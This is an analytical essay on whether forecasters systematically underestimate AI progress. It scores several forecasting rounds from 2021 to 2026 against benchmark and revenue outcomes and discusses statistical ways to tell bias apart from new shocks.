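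An outcome has a 50% chance of landing above an unbiased forecaster's updated median, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that the forecaster underestimates progress in two rounds running is therefore 1 in 4, and in five rounds running it is 1 in 32. These figures hold even if outcomes within each round are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

The table below compares adding questions to one round with adding rounds of four questions each. It assumes that every round has an average surprise of 1, that the forecasters' spreads are right, and that τ and ρ are both 0.5.

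| Questions | Estimated bias, all in one round | Chance it is positive | Estimated bias, four per round | Chance it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 75% | 0.29 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 77% | 0.44 | 88% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 78% | 0.55 | 95% |
| 16 | 0.32 | 78% | 0.62 | 98% |

Errors can be uncorrelated without being independent, and this matters just after a big change. The forecaster who was torn between trends of 6 and 14 points a year predicted 10. The score rises by 14, and the forecaster becomes 90% confident in the faster trend, so their new average is 13.2. That is 0.8 too low if the faster trend is real and 7.2 too high if it isn't. The expected error is zero, but the forecast has a 90% chance of being slightly too low. A small miss just after a large one is therefore weak evidence of bias if the forecast is an average rather than a median, which here would have been 14.

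Overlapping periods reduce the evidence more, because forecasters can't learn from an outcome they don't know yet. Suppose they forecast in January for the end of December, and again in July for the end of the following June. The periods share six months, and anything unforeseen in those months affects both errors. With equal, independent monthly shocks, as before, the correlation between the errors is the number of shared months divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths in months. Here the correlation is 6/√(12 × 12) = 0.5, so the two rounds count as only 2/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.3 independent rounds.

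### The benchmarks of mid-2023

Steinhardt's contest had a second round that didn't overlap with the first. The first round's questions closed in June 2022, and Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to predict the scores for June 2023, so they could all have known about the miss on MATH.

Over that year, the best MATH score rose from 50.3% to 69.6%. Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU had an average surprise of only about 0.1. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly faster progress than he did and was, if anything, a little more accurate. Steinhardt had been even further off than the contest's forecasters the year before, so he appears to have corrected the error in a single update.

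Hypermind's forecasters did less well. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was far above it, for the second year running. Part of this miss was avoidable, because Steinhardt had pointed out, when their MMLU median was 72.5%, that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. But the record score came from GPT-4, whose result wasn't public until the following year, so forecasters can't be blamed for not using it. One participant had learned of it early and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason.

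The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are harder to fit into this round, because they forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. In August 2023, Steinhardt compared their forecasts for 2024 with those of the Metaculus crowd, who had an extra year of information. The crowd gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 25% chance for MATH. It gave chances of 30% and 15% that the scores would be above the 95th percentiles of the tournament's AI experts. All four chances should have been about 5%, since a 95th percentile leaves a 5% chance of a higher score.

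The superforecasters' early answers show that news could take a while to reach them. In the tournament's opening stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had just scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning against underestimating progress. The 2024 results showed that their final forecasts were still too low.

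### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next round began around the end of 2024, when AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the year ahead. The 421 respondents were an unusual group of forecasters. Epoch AI reports that most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and that 73% claimed some experience in AI. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

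These forecasters already expected fast progress, and their benchmark forecasts were close. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where a score of 1 matches the human experts' reference solutions, their median was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. With a spread of 1 on the log-odds scale, the average surprise on the four benchmarks scored in percent is about 0.3. Adding RE-Bench would bring the average closer to zero.

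The reasons respondents gave for the misses don't point to a single habit. On Cybench, some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, as they often do once models begin to master a benchmark.

The respondents made a much larger error on AI companies' revenue, which reached $30.4 billion, nearly double their median forecast of $16 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure was $4.7 billion, so the median implied 3.4-fold growth. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion, and 3.4-fold growth from there would give about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about half of the miss on a log scale. The other half comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true starting figure.

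Other questions about the effects of AI gave mixed results. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for hacking, 30% for weapons such as biological ones, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, which would happen about 12% of the time if the questions were independent and the chances were right. But respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

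This round does not prove that forecasters had learned, because few of the respondents are known to have taken part in the earlier rounds, and people who expect fast progress might have been accurate all along. About a third of those on the leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so the survey's median combines forecasts made before the jump with forecasts made after it. Still, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a belief in fast progress over decades evidently made little difference to accuracy over one year.

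The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected still faster progress in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. During 2025, the group also pushed back its forecasts of when AI would transform the world. So in the same year, one group forecast progress that was too fast, another was about right on benchmarks, and both underestimated revenue, one slightly and the other greatly.

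### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger series in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that the institute plans to continue for three years. The panel started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers, and also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. This group is much broader than AI Digest's respondents, and its forecasts for 2026 have mostly predicted slower AI progress than has occurred.

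Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was low but still higher than most panellists' forecasts. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. More than half a year before the panel, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Most panellists therefore expected less progress than those respondents did, even though they had more information and were forecasting for a deadline one year later. An unforeseeable shock can't explain that difference between the groups.

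Next, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked its panel of 277 experts, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year later. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies about 6% within the first year, a surprise of about 1.6. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, but even 81% implies only about 10% for the first year and a surprise of 1.3.

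The forecasts for hard coding problems are a better test of learning. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that participants in its 2022 tournament underestimated AI on three benchmarks. The fourth wave of the panel ran from 20 November to 20 December, so its members could have known this. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed.

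This apparent five-year error comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the best models before it had solved one each. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so its score of 33% is compatible with a true rate close to the forecast. Todd's figure of 53% by the end of 2025 would mean eight problems solved, which is harder to attribute to luck. The reader also noted that the earlier models had together solved three different problems, or 20%. A forecaster who knew this might have hesitated to predict a best score of only 14% a year later.

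In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it like the 50% horizon in Cotra's forecast, but for an 80% chance of success, so it is shorter. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the wave opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had made most of the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year before the survey closed.

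The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. Cotra describes the long-run trend for the 50% horizon, from 2019 to 2025, as slightly less than two doublings a year, which is nearly the same. But in early April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would become 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year, a range that includes Todd's prediction of 6. The median expert therefore seems to have extrapolated the old trend, more than a year after evidence for a faster one had begun to build up.

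The experts' longer forecast is stranger. They gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight at the end of 2030, it would double only about once every three years. Perhaps the experts expected a slowdown or answered the two questions without comparing them.

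The final results for 2026 will come in after the year ends, and even then the 80% horizon may be hard to measure precisely. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the horizon finishes the year at 6 hours and the experts' spread was as wide as Cotra's, their surprise will be about 1.0. Until the deadline, censoring makes the panel look slower than it will once all the results are in.

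### Scoring several groups over the same months

Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that only company leaders had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it less. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July.

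The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He thinks he had corrected the causes of those two misses by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may even be too high. Forecasters have also been right so far to expect AI to have little effect on employment and economic output.

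Todd's ranking is useful because it compares every group on the same events, but it is an informal comparison of forecasts that he chose from one period, and he made it just after AI's most spectacular results in mathematics. A public list of predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), suggests more strongly that company leaders expect progress too soon. By September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows and marked four as missed. All four overestimated progress. Three came from company leaders, including Elon Musk, who predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site collects the most attention-getting predictions, which tend to be bold.

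The direction of an error also depends on what someone measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could have underestimated progress on METR's benchmark while greatly overestimating it on useful work. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. His technical predictions from 2021 mostly held up, but he expected more AI propaganda and political persuasion than there was.

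### How many rounds are there?

This table lists the scored rounds by group, leaving out groups whose forecasts run for decades.

| Forecasters | Period | Direction on AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contestants | 2021 to mid-2022 | Much too slow on MATH and MMLU |
| Hypermind contestants | Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | Too slow on MMLU, within range on MATH |
| Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt | Mid-2022 to mid-2023 | About right |
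| Superforecasters | 2022 to 2025 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | 2025 to 2026 | Too slow so far |
| Experts | 2022 to 2025 | Somewhat too slow |
| Experts | 2025 to 2026 | Too slow so far |
| AI Digest respondents | 2025 | About right |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Too slow so far |
| Company leaders | 2025 to 2026 | Slightly too fast |

The 11 rows cover only about four separate periods: the year to mid-2022, the year to mid-2023, 2025 and 2026. The 2022 tournament spans the gap between the second and third. No group has more than two rounds that don't overlap. The panel's waves don't add any yet, because its forecasts from December 2025 and May 2026, both for the end of 2026, share eight months. Assuming steady monthly shocks, their correlation is about 0.8. The panel's forecasts from August 2025 also share five months with the AI Digest survey,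 which gives a correlation of about 0.35, so those two together count as about 1.5 rounds.

Superforecasters have the clearest repeated miss. An unbiased group would forecast AI progress that was too slow twice in a row one time in four, so the repetition alone is weak evidence of bias. The size of the misses adds some evidence. From the 2022 tournament alone, superforecasters' estimated bias is 0.40, with an 83% chance that it is positive. If the misses in the panel's round turn out to average 1.0 over four questions, the estimate rises to 0.53 and the chance to 92%. This combined estimate assumes that the two groups of superforecasters share one bias, although many of the individuals may differ.

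### New shocks or too little correction?

Forecasters may have learned from each miss and then been surprised by something new, or they may have moved only part of the way toward the evidence each time. Either could produce a run of misses in the same direction, so the run alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

An invented example shows how the three forecasters differ. A score has been rising by 6 points a year, then rises by 14 points a year for three years and by 8 points a year for the next two. The full learner expects last year's growth to continue. The half-corrector predicts the midpoint between its last forecast and the last outcome. The forecaster with a fixed bias predicts last year's growth minus 3 points.

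| Year | Actual growth | Full learner's error | Half-corrector's error | Error with a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +8 | +8 | +11 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| 4 | 8 | −6 | −5 | −3 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | −2.5 | +3 |

After one surprise, the half-corrector keeps predicting progress that is too slow, but misses by less each year. A slowdown would best distinguish this forecaster from one with a fixed bias. The half-corrector would then predict progress that is too fast for several years, while the forecaster with a fixed bias would soon go back to predicting progress that is too slow. AI progress hasn't slowed in a way that allows this test.

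Continued acceleration makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Suppose growth increases by a points every year and forecasters close a fraction k of each gap. Their error settles at a/k. If a is 2 and k is 0.5, their forecasts will settle at 4 points too low each year for as long as the acceleration lasts. Even forecasters who close the whole gap each year (k = 1) will be 2 points too low. These errors would look just like a directional bias, and if the acceleration continued they would be one, since forecasters could learn to expect it. But the errors would reverse, with forecasts becoming too high, if growth began to slow.

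The record contains some good evidence of learning. Steinhardt missed once and was then well calibrated. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey after slightly overestimating benchmark progress in 2025, and then underestimated progress in 2026. In addition to underestimating the time horizon, Cotra expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of the year, and it was 174 by November. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. We should expect errors and revisions to change direction like this when people use the evidence well.

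Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They call this acceleration very unexpected and calculate that it is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their forecasts had been too fast in 2025, so a new shock is the natural explanation for their surprise in 2026.

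The panel seems more likely to have corrected too little. Its members extrapolated an old doubling time after the trend had changed, and most gave FrontierMath forecasts for 2026 below what a less selective survey had already forecast for 2025. Between the first and eighth waves, superforecasters did raise their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. A single upward revision is compatible with either reading. But if both groups keep revising upward wave after wave, each revision predicts the next, which means they are correcting too little.

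Both accounts are probably true, but of different people. Those who follow AI benchmarks closely seem to correct most of an error within a year, and their remaining misses come mainly from new developments. Broad panels of experts and superforecasters seem to correct more slowly. This division relies partly on hindsight, because Steinhardt and Cotra are known partly for having forecast well, and some of the forecasters who are accurate in any one round were lucky.

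Several more rounds would help, but a purely statistical test would take a long time. If each year's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the next year's, an analyst would need about 29 pairs of consecutive years to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Checking whether forecasters missed something they could have known will be quicker. When the 2026 questions resolve, evaluators can compare each forecast with a simple extrapolation of the recent trend, made on the day of the forecast. If the extrapolation was much closer, the forecasters corrected too little. If it missed by just as much, a new shock is the more likely cause.
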